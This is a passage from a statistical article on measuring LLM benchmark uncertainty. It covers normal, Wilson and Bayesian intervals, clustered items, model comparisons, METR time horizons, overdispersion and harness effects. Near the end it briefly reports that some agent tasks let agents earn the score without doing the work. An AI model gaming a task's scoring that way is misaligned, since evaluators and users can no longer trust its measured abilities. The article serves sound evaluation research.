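as long as k is small compared with √n and the exponent isn't large. Because of the cube, doubling the distance from the mean requires 64 times as many contributions for the same relative accuracy. For items with a 1% success rate, the normal approximation to a one-in-a-million upper tail is accurate to about 10% only with roughly 3 million items. The approximation to the central half of the distribution is useful long before that.

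### When averages do not become normal

Some quantities fail the theorem's conditions, and collecting more data then doesn't help in the usual way.

Suppose each task that an agent performs costs at least $1, and the probability that it costs more than x dollars is x^(−1.5). The average cost is $3, but the variance is infinite. A thousand tasks cost $3,000 on average, and the chance that they cost more than $6,000 is about 0.6%. When they do, it is nearly always because a single task cost more than $3,000. The average of many tasks still settles near $3, but halving its typical error takes about eight times as many tasks, compared with four times as many when the variance is finite. Its rescaled distribution approaches a skewed curve with a heavy tail instead of a normal curve.

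A spending limit makes the variance finite, so the theorem applies again, but convergence can be extremely slow, and a large finite variance causes much the same trouble in practice as an infinite one. If the evaluator stops every task at $10,000, β is about 260. Shevtsova's bound for 1,000 tasks is then about 2.5, which is uninformative because an error in a probability can't exceed 1. The bound reaches 0.01 only at about 60 million tasks. Taleb (2020) argues in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that most standard statistics comes from theorems designed for thin tails, and that analysts facing extreme distributions must adapt these theorems to finite samples or abandon them.

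A shared cause can keep an average from becoming normal even when every contribution is bounded. Suppose a server setting changes from day to day, so a model's accuracy on every item is 66% on half the days and 58% on the others. Within a day, 1,000 answers are independent and the score is close to normal, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Across days, the scores form two clusters. A normal model with the same overall mean and standard deviation, 62% and 4.3 points, gives an 18% chance of a score between 61% and 63%, but the actual chance is 2.4%. Increasing the benchmark to 10,000 items narrows the clusters and leaves almost no scores between them, so the distribution moves further from the normal. A single large choice, such as the software package around the model, can dominate a set of results in the same way.

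Contributions can also multiply instead of adding. If a task has 20 stages, and each multiplies the total time by 1.5 or 1/1.5 with equal probability, the logarithm of the time is a sum of 20 independent terms. The theorem then applies to the logarithm, so the time is approximately log-normal. With a starting value of 1 hour, the median is 1 hour, the mean is 5.0 hours and the standard deviation is 19 hours. The probability that the task takes more than 100 hours is 0.59%. The log-normal approximation gives 0.55%, while a normal model with the correct mean and standard deviation gives 0.00003%.

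The log-normal approximation is also inaccurate in its tails. The mean of such a product depends heavily on rare, very large values, so the log-normal's estimate of the mean can get worse as the number of stages increases, even while its fit to the middle of the distribution improves. It overstates the mean time by 4% with 20 stages and by 54% with 200.

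## Benchmark scores

A benchmark score is an average over items, so evaluators usually justify a normal error model by the central limit theorem rather than by maximum entropy. Miller's standard errors rely on that theorem and treat the items as a sample from a larger population of questions. Several later papers extend or criticize them. The method is unreliable when a benchmark has few items or when its items are related.

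### Where the standard error comes from

Miller splits the score on item i into two parts:

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the model's average score on the item over many attempts, and εᵢ is the luck of a single attempt. For n independent items, the variance of the benchmark average is

(Var(x) + average of σᵢ²)/n

where Var(x) measures how much the items differ from each other and σᵢ² is the variance of repeated attempts at item i. An evaluator can estimate the total without separating the two parts. If s̄ is the average score, the standard error is

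√(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)))

For right-or-wrong items, this is practically the same as the formula √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n) in the first section, but it also works for partial credit. The technical report on Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, applied the right-or-wrong formula to fractional scores too. Miller points out that this tends to make the intervals too wide.

Asking each question several times reduces only the variance that comes from luck in the model's answers. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. A single answer then has a variance of 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from luck. Two attempts per question cut the variance of the average score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

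Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove luck from the scores. In a true-or-false test with the same spread of probabilities, a model at temperature zero always gives its likelier answer, so every item scores 0 or 1. This removes the luck but raises the variance between items from 1/12 to 1/4, and further attempts at the same items can't reduce that variance.

### How often a 95% interval contains the true accuracy

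In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept methods based on the central limit theorem (CLT) for benchmarks with thousands of items. They object to using them on small benchmarks, which are becoming more common because expert-written tasks are expensive. Their examples include a mathematics competition with 15 problems, a set of 75 machine-learning contests, and FrontierMath, whose roughly 300 problems fall into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

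They tested the intervals on simulated benchmarks, where the true accuracy is known. They drew 100 accuracies evenly from the range 0 to 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 benchmarks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000. They then measured the coverage of each kind of interval, which is the share of intervals that contain the true accuracy. A 95% interval should have a coverage of 95%.

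The normal interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, fell short. Bowyer and colleagues report a coverage of 92.5% for 100 items. An exact calculation for the same set-up gives the other figures in this table:

| Items | Coverage of the 95% normal interval | Benchmarks with every item right or every item wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 77% | 18% |
| 30 | 87% | 6% |
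| 100 | 92.5% | 2% |

Most of the shortfall comes from perfect and zero scores, as the last column shows. If a model gets every item right or every item wrong, s̄(1 − s̄) is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. Among benchmarks with at least one right and one wrong answer, coverage is about 94% for 10, 30 or 100 items. The averages in the table therefore depend on how often perfect and zero scores occur, and a simulation that draws accuracies uniformly from 0 to 1 produces many of them.

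Normal intervals can also fail on real benchmarks once models become good at the tasks. If a model's true accuracy is 98% and the benchmark has 50 independent items, the normal interval contains that value only 64% of the time. Using data from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics contest, Bowyer and colleagues found that some normal intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

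Bootstrap intervals also did badly. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the observed answers, with repetition allowed, and measures how much the average varies between them. When all the answers are correct, every new sample is perfect, so this interval also has no width. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average because the formula already gives the standard error.

Two alternatives came close to the stated coverage at every size: an interval that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 and a Bayesian one. The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After k correct answers out of n, the plausibility of an accuracy θ is proportional to

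θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This is a beta distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95%.

The simulation favours the Bayesian method because it draws the accuracies from the distribution that the method assumes, so Bayesian intervals must have exactly the right coverage when averaged over those draws. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with accuracies concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small benchmarks, but their coverage generally didn't fall below that of the normal intervals, and the excess width shrank quickly as the number of items grew.

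Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal interval is good enough when its assumptions hold. But they argue that evaluators can rarely tell in advance how many items that requires, and that the alternatives take no more effort and do no worse on large benchmarks. They disagree with Miller less than their title suggests, since Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark. At that size, the choice of interval seldom matters unless the score is close to 0 or 100%.

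### 48 correct answers out of 50

Suppose a model answers 48 of 50 independent items correctly. The score is 96%, the standard error is √(0.96 × 0.04/50), or 2.8 points, and the normal interval extends 5.4 points in each direction. Here it is beside three alternatives:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Normal | 90.6% to 101.4% |
| Wilson | 86.5% to 98.9% |
| Bayesian, with all accuracies equally plausible at first | 86.5% to 98.8% |
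| Clopper–Pearson | 86.3% to 99.5% |

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It guarantees a coverage of at least 95%, and Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary.

Wilson's interval also treats the average as normal. The difference lies in the standard error. The simple formula calculates it from the observed score, while Wilson's method calculates it separately for each candidate accuracy θ. The interval consists of every θ that satisfies

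(s̄ − θ)² ≤ z²θ(1 − θ)/n

where z is 1.96. Solving this quadratic gives the limits

(s̄ + z²/2n ± z√(s̄(1 − s̄)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If the true accuracy on a 50-item benchmark is 86.5%, the standard error is 4.8 points, and a score of 96% is 1.96 standard errors above the true accuracy. If the true accuracy is 98.9%, the standard error is only 1.5 points, so the same score is 1.96 standard errors below it. Wilson's interval runs between these two values, extending 9.5 points below the score and 2.9 points above it. Its coverage isn't exactly 95%, because the number of correct answers can only change in whole steps. For a true accuracy of 98%, its coverage is 92%, compared with 64% for the normal interval.

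The choice of method can affect a decision. Suppose a developer requires an accuracy of at least 90%. A normal model centred on 96% gives a 1.5% probability that the true accuracy is below 90%, while the Bayesian calculation gives 10%.

The normal and Wilson methods give similar intervals for mid-range scores. For the first section's score of 62% on 100 items, Wilson's interval is 52.2% to 70.9%, less than a point from the normal one at each end. With 50 items, the normal interval extends past 100% if the model misses one to three. If the model misses none, the interval has zero width, a case that belongs under rare failures.

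The upper limit of 101.4% is impossible, and the NeurIPS checklist warns about such values. The checklist also asks authors to state how they calculated their error bars and which sources of variation the bars capture, such as the choice of test items or the random starting point of training. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) and *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) both reproduce this advice almost word for word. The checklist does not recommend a replacement for the normal interval. For right-or-wrong items, its request to verify the "Normality of errors" can apply only to the average.

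### Groups of related items

Many benchmarks contain several questions about the same passage, or several versions of the same problem. A model that misreads the passage may get all of the questions wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller recommends a standard error that allows for this. Its square is the usual squared standard error plus

(1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

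where the sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same group. If scores within a group tend to be high together or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

Miller calculated clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks: DROP and RACE-H, which test reading comprehension, and MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages. Dividing the number of items by the square of the ratio of the clustered to the unclustered standard error gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

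| Benchmark | Items | Groups | Grouped standard error divided by the simple one | Equivalent number of independent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many items as RACE-H but provides less information about a model's accuracy on new passages.

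When all groups have the same size, a simple formula gives the loss. Let m be the number of items per group and ρ the correlation between the scores of two items in the same group. The total score of a group then has a variance of mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², where σ² is the variance of one item's score. Independent items would give mσ². The variance of the average is therefore larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

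which survey statisticians call the design effect. If 100 items form ten groups of ten with ρ = 0.74, the factor is 7.7, so the benchmark is worth about 13 independent items.

The value of 0.74 comes from *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), which tests the formula on real results from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many versions of school mathematics problems from templates. A small mathematics model attempted a large pool of these problems. Qiu then repeatedly drew 100 problems from the pool, from either many templates or few, and checked whether a 95% interval from each draw contained the model's score on the whole pool. The last column shows intervals from a bootstrap that resamples whole templates instead of single problems.

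| Templates × versions | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, treating problems as independent | Coverage, resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The first row exceeds 95% because the draws used up much of a limited pool of templates, so the scores varied less than the formula predicts.

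The 51% coverage in the bottom row is low almost entirely because the standard error is too small, not because of the normal curve. The intervals there extended about 6.8 points in each direction, while the scores had a standard deviation of 9.2 points. Intervals that narrow would have a coverage of only about 54% even if the scores were exactly normal.

Resampling whole templates helps, but ten templates are too few to show reliably how much templates vary. The problem is more severe on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories. Intervals made by resampling repositories had 53% coverage for draws of 40 tasks from two repositories, and zero coverage for draws from a single repository, because there was nothing to resample. Qiu instead estimated ρ from earlier results and multiplied the width of the simple interval by the square root of the design effect.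 This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the grouped GSM-Symbolic draws and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench. The correction did not work for the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts, where coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten.

Tasks from the same repository are much less alike than versions of the same problem. The median ρ on SWE-bench was 0.034, and 40 tasks from two repositories still gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

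Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped items, giving each group its own accuracy drawn from a beta distribution around the model's overall accuracy. On small benchmarks, neither the simple standard error nor Miller's grouped version gave the right coverage. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave the right coverage at every size, though it again had the advantage of assuming the process that generated the data. The simulation makes items in the same group strongly related, with ρ above one half in most cases, which is realistic for templates like those in GSM-Symbolic but much too high for repositories like those in SWE-bench.

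Evaluators have to decide what counts as a group. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, has no labels for shared sources, so Qiu grouped its problems by subject and difficulty. When each draw included only some of these groups, the scores varied much more than the simple formula predicts, and the design effect described the increase fairly well. The scores varied more because some draws contained harder problems than others. The extra variation disappeared when every draw had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels.

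### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same items, Miller recommends analysing the difference on each item. Hard items tend to be hard for both models, and this shared difficulty cancels in the difference. If r is the correlation between the two models' item scores, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B)

Suppose model A answers 405 of 500 items correctly (81%) and model B answers 385 (77%). Both are right on 370 items, only A is right on 35, only B is right on 15, and both are wrong on 80. The correlation between their item scores is 0.70, and the standard error of the 4-point difference is 1.4 points. The 95% interval runs from about 1.3 to 6.7 points in A's favour. An evaluator who had only the two averages would have to leave out the correlation. The standard error would then be 2.6 points, and the interval would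 run from −1.0 to 9.0 points. Because that interval includes zero, the evaluator could not tell which model is better.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of items needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the 5% significance level, an evaluator needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² · V/δ²

items, where V is the variance of the difference on a single item. Miller's example has scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both models, a correlation of 0.5 and a difference of 3 points. Miller takes V to be 1/9 and arrives at 969 items. But a correlation of 0.5 gives 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24, which is 1/12, so 727 items would be enough. For the two models above, V is 0.098 and the answer is about 860.

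In the simulations of Bowyer and colleagues, the normal interval for a difference between two models also had too little coverage on small benchmarks, with or without pairing. Replacing the normal curve with Student's t distribution raised the coverage but gave intervals more than 100 points wide on the smallest benchmarks. Bayesian intervals worked for both paired and unpaired comparisons. They also let an evaluator state the probability that one model is better than the other, which a confidence interval doesn't provide.

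Some benchmarks report measures that aren't averages over items, such as the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. The central limit theorem doesn't apply directly to the F1 score. Bowyer and colleagues estimate the probabilities of the four possible outcomes (true and false positives, true and false negatives), draw many plausible sets of values for them, and calculate the F1 score for each set. They use the middle 95% of the results as the interval for the score.

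A leaderboard compares many models at once, which adds another complication. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a paper about a software library for these tests, reanalysed nine models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with 14,042 questions. The scores came from the Llama 3 report and ranged from 69.4% to 89.9%. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. If all the models were equally good, 36 tests at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms on average. Chandrahas used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 36, the next smallest by 35 and so on, and never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally accurate.)

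After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. They were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Without the correction, all three would be significant at the 5% level, with p-values between about 0.02 and 0.03.

This result reflects missing data more than it reflects the models, because Chandrahas had only the average scores and could not pair the models' answers. If the item scores of neighbouring models had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of each difference would be half as large, and all three gaps would remain significant after the correction. Chandrahas therefore describes three as an upper limit. Publishing the result for every item would let readers run the stronger, paired test.

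### METR's time horizons

Some headline numbers come from a curve fitted to item scores. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the evaluation organisation METR updates with new results, reports how long a task can be, in terms of the time a human expert needs, before an AI agent's chance of success drops to 50%. METR estimates the human time for each task, usually as the geometric mean of successful human attempts, and runs the agent on each task six times. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

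P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success declines. The log-odds of success, ln(P/(1 − P)), equal b(ln h − ln t), so plotting them against ln t gives a straight line. Doubling the human time lowers the log-odds by the same amount whether the task takes one minute or ten hours.

Variation between tasks adds more to a benchmark score's standard error than variation between runs of the same task. According to METR's page, an agent based on GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks have a success rate of one half, two-thirds of the variance comes from differences between tasks. By Miller's formula, running each task six times instead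 of once would then reduce the standard error by only about 15%.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gives METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower limit is 6.7 hours below the estimate and the upper limit is 54 hours above it. A normal error model centered on the estimate, with a 95% interval of the same width, would have a standard error of about 15 hours and give a 22% probability that the time horizon is negative.

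A normal model for the logarithm of the time horizon avoids negative values but doesn't fit either. It implies that the limits lie the same factor below and above the estimate, but the lower limit is the estimate divided by 2.3 and the upper limit is the estimate multiplied by 5.5. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes this asymmetry to the agent being close to solving the whole task suite. When an agent succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the data show that its time horizon is long but contain little information about how long. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) counts about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. The upper limit of 66 hours is therefore well outside the range of the data and depends on the shape of the fitted curve. METR later labelled measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

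That note also lists uncertainties that the interval doesn't include, such as the choice of a logistic curve. METR had just corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, and the correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to test the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve and found that the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted held-out results better than the straight line did.

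METR calculates its intervals as if the human times were exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that allowing for random error in those times widens the intervals by only 14%. A systematic error has a much larger effect. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow by the typical difference between two people, every time horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Including the failed human attempts raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the time horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate.

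METR doesn't publish time horizons for a 99% success rate because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

### Errors outside the interval

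A confidence interval for a benchmark score covers random variation in which items the benchmark contains and in how the model answers them. Buran and Čadek found in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that the variation in answers across repeated runs can exceed what the binomial formula allows. The interval doesn't cover bias that many items share, which averaging can't reduce.

Contamination occurs when a model has seen benchmark questions or their answers during training, and it can bias a score in a way that a larger sample does not correct. Suppose a model can solve 55% of new questions but has memorized the answers to 10% of the items. Its expected score is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.55, or 59.5%. On 1,000 items, the 95% interval around that score runs from 56.5% to 62.5%, which excludes the model's 55% accuracy on new questions. With 10,000 items and the same share memorized, the interval narrows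 to between 58.5% and 60.5% and still excludes 55%.

Mistakes in the answer key matter most when scores are high. If both misses in the 48-out-of-50 example were correct answers that the key marked as wrong, the corrected score would be 50 out of 50, and Wilson's interval would run from 92.9% to 100% instead of from 86.5% to 98.9%. Tasks for agents have similar faults. In a January release note for a larger version of its task suite, METR (2026) said it had changed or removed tasks mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring functions had errors, or agents could easily earn the score without doing the work.

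The items may also be a poor sample of what the evaluator cares about. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues object to treating a benchmark's prompts as a random sample from real use, because the relevant population depends on the application (*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*). Miller's larger population of questions is in effect the one the benchmark's authors drew from, and it may differ from the questions a hospital or a software company would ask.

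METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, have clear success criteria and require little background knowledge. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, far more than the factor of about 12 between the ends of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon.

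## Variation between runs and ways of eliciting a capability

An interval based on the benchmark's items leaves out several reasons a model's score can change. Even when nothing else changes, the model's answers vary by chance. The servers and test machines may also differ between runs, and the evaluator could have chosen a different prompt, budget or agent program. Chance variation within a fixed set-up often looks normally distributed on a large benchmark, but the effects of elicitation often don't, because most of them come from a few choices.

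### Repeated runs of one set-up

Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, temperature and agent software ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within each combination, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviations were between 0.7 and 1.8 points. They applied the Shapiro–Wilk test, which compares the sorted scores with those expected from a normal distribution, and eleven of the twelve combinations passed at the 5% level. The single failure is weak evidence against normality, because at least one of twelve would fail 46% of the time even if all were normal. The passes are also weak evidence that the tails are normal, because ten runs can reveal only large departures from normality.

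Results on single tasks are much less regular. Qwen3-32B tried twice, at temperature zero, to fix the same problem in Django, a web framework. The two attempts were identical for 93 tokens (fragments of text), then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first attempt looked in one file and inserted its code in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task. If such differences arise independently across tasks, the total over 500 tasks is close to normal, by the central limit theorem.

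For one run of n right-or-wrong tasks, *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives the luck part of Miller's variance formula as

(μ − μ² − σ²)/n

where μ is the average success probability and σ² is the variance of that probability between tasks. The more the tasks differ, the steadier the total. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' combinations, the coding model DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If every task had a success probability of 34.4%, the standard deviation would be 2.1 points. The model would also solve 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 0.5% of them all five times. The measured figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, so it must have found some tasks much easier than others.

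A single task offers no such averaging. In the flight-delay experiment of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, where each run produced one program, the average scores of the six agent-model pairings differed by less than the typical standard deviation between runs of one pairing. When they compared two agents on the same model using three-run averages, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. They estimated that reliably detecting the differences they saw between agents on the same model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran each configuration 30 times on six benchmarks and also found so much overlap between configurations that comparing one run of each could reverse their ranking.

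### When results vary more than the binomial predicts

Overdispersion is variation between results beyond what the assumed model, usually the binomial, predicts. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports a possible case. In 23 runs of the same configuration on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use, scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If task results were independent, the standard deviation expected with that mean would be at most 4.7 points, and it would be that high only if all the tasks were equally hard. With 23 runs, chance could explain the excess. But if the tasks differ in difficulty as much as they do on SWE-bench, the limit is much lower, and something must have shifted the results of many tasks together. A language model graded the answers and wrote new grading criteria for each run. This adds randomness,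 but the limit already allows for it if grading errors are independent between tasks.

Buran and Čadek model overdispersion in repeated attempts at the same task. They start from the Rasch model, in which

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the probability that an agent solves a task. Under a binomial model, every attempt by that agent at that task succeeds with probability p. Buran and Čadek replace the binomial with a beta-binomial distribution, which adds a step. In its usual form, the agent's actual success probability q on the task comes from a beta distribution with density proportional to

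q^(κp − 1) · (1 − q)^(κ(1 − p) − 1)

and the attempts then succeed independently with probability q. The average of q is still p. The concentration parameter κ controls how closely q clusters around p, and the number of successes in n attempts has a variance of

np(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)/(κ + 1)]

The correlation between two attempts at the same task is 1/(κ + 1). When κ is very large, the distribution is practically binomial. When κ is close to zero, the agent either nearly always solves the task or nearly always fails. For ten attempts with p = 0.5:

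| κ | Correlation between attempts | Standard deviation of the number of successes | Chance of no successes or ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (binomial) | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 2.1 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 3.2 | 18% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.7 | 35% |

With a single attempt per task, n − 1 is zero and κ drops out of the formula, so an evaluator who runs a benchmark once can't learn anything about κ from the variance of the results.

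Buran and Čadek fitted the model to results from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. The beta-binomial version fitted both markedly better than the binomial one, and the fits indicated high overdispersion. The ranking of agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.995, but the standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty. Both findings make sense if κ changes the spread of the results but not their average. Suppose two agents each attempt 30 equally hard tasks ten times, with average scores of 45% and 55%. The binomial standard error of the difference is about 4.1 points, so the gap is 2.5 standard errors. With κ = 2, the standard error doubles and the gap is only 1.2 standard errors.

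A low κ doesn't necessarily mean that anything changed between attempts. One agent may be unusually good at a task that other agents find hard, and the Rasch model can't represent this because it gives each agent a single ability number. *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, gave similar results on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. The distribution of success rates was asymmetric and had two peaks, and a beta-binomial model again fitted better than a binomial one.

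The beta distribution can also describe the differences between tasks, without assigning each task its own difficulty. With p = 0.344 and κ = 0.7, it predicts that DeepSWE-preview solves 54.5% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 16.5% in all five, close to the measured 52.9% and 15.5%. It also predicts a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs. The results for single tasks are therefore strongly overdispersed, while the total varies less between runs than the binomial formula predicts.

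### Changes in the environment

Agents write and run programs during an evaluation, so their scores depend on the machines as well as the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six limits on computing resources. Under the strictest limit, the system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended memory, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. With no limit, only 0.5% failed for that reason, and the score was 6 points higher.

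Most of that gain came from the loosest limits. Tripling the allowance cut infrastructure errors to 2.1%, but the score stayed within the noise because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Loosening the limits further cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4 points, because the agent could now use methods that needed the extra memory, such as installing large software libraries. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts at each, multiplying the memory by five raised the score by only 1.54 points. That is about one run-to-run standard deviation in Bjarnason and colleagues' data, but unlike run-to-run noise, this difference doesn't shrink when the evaluator repeats the test on the same machines.

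Crashes can turn a success into a failure but can't do the reverse, so these errors are also lopsided. A normal error model centred on zero doesn't represent this asymmetry, even if its standard deviation is right. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

Faulty tasks have similar effects. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing the defects raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.958.

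A model's score can also depend on which company serves it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, tested several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Scores differed between providers for every model. Some providers cut answers short or returned errors, and one ignored the setting for reasoning effort, so all three levels gave the same performance. Epoch AI also cites the developer MiniMax, which reported that its model scored 23 points higher on τ-bench, a customer-service test, through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one.

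### Prompts and sampling budgets

Prompt wording has little effect on some models. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from a law school admission test under a minimal prompt, a prompt that prescribed a method of reasoning, and a prompt that demanded only the letter of the answer. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between prompts for any model, and for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 the data ruled out differences of more than 2 points. But the six frontier models scored between 93% and 99%, which left little room for a better prompt to help. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for an open model on GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much.

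Other results are less reassuring. *From Canonical to Complex* (2025) compared 17 prompts on undergraduate thermodynamics questions, with three runs of each. Average accuracy ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, a gap of 0.18. The run-to-run standard deviation was 0.05, so 17 equally good prompts would typically show a gap of about 0.10. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured the gap between the best and worst prompt variants for ten small models. When classifying text as positive or negative, the gap was 2.8 points for one Qwen model and 91.6 points for a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Model size didn't predict which models were sensitive to the prompt.

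The sampling budget and settings can matter more than the wording. When Ku turned off the reasoning that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 write before answering, accuracy fell by up to 8 points. Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview in a minimal agent program they wrote, and it averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature zero. An evaluator who chose temperature zero to make the results repeatable would have understated the model's capability by about a third.

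### Agent software

The software that gives a model its tools and manages its conversation is often called a harness or scaffold. Several papers report large effects from changing it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects published examples, and *Harness-Bench* (2026) tests many models in several harnesses on 26 tasks that involve images. *DeltaScience* (2026) does something similar with scientific problems. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) looks at the adapter that connects a general-purpose agent, OpenClaw, to a coding benchmark. In each row below, the model stays the same:

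| Source | Model | Change | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | GLM 5.1 | Bare adapter to full adapter | 19.3% to 71.2% |
| *Harness-Bench* | Kimi-K3 | Claude Code to Codex | 60.9 to 28.1 |
| *Harness-Bench* | GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Code to Codex | 52.9 to 71.2 |
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | Claude Opus 4.5 | Standard research harness to Claude Code | 45.9% to 55.4% |
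| *DeltaScience* | HY4 | CodeBuddy to DSH | 11.0 points higher |

In comparisons like these, chance variation can look like an effect of the software. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing only the harness moved GPT-4o's score on τ-bench by up to 26.7 points. That is four tasks out of 15, and the noise in a single trial was about two tasks.

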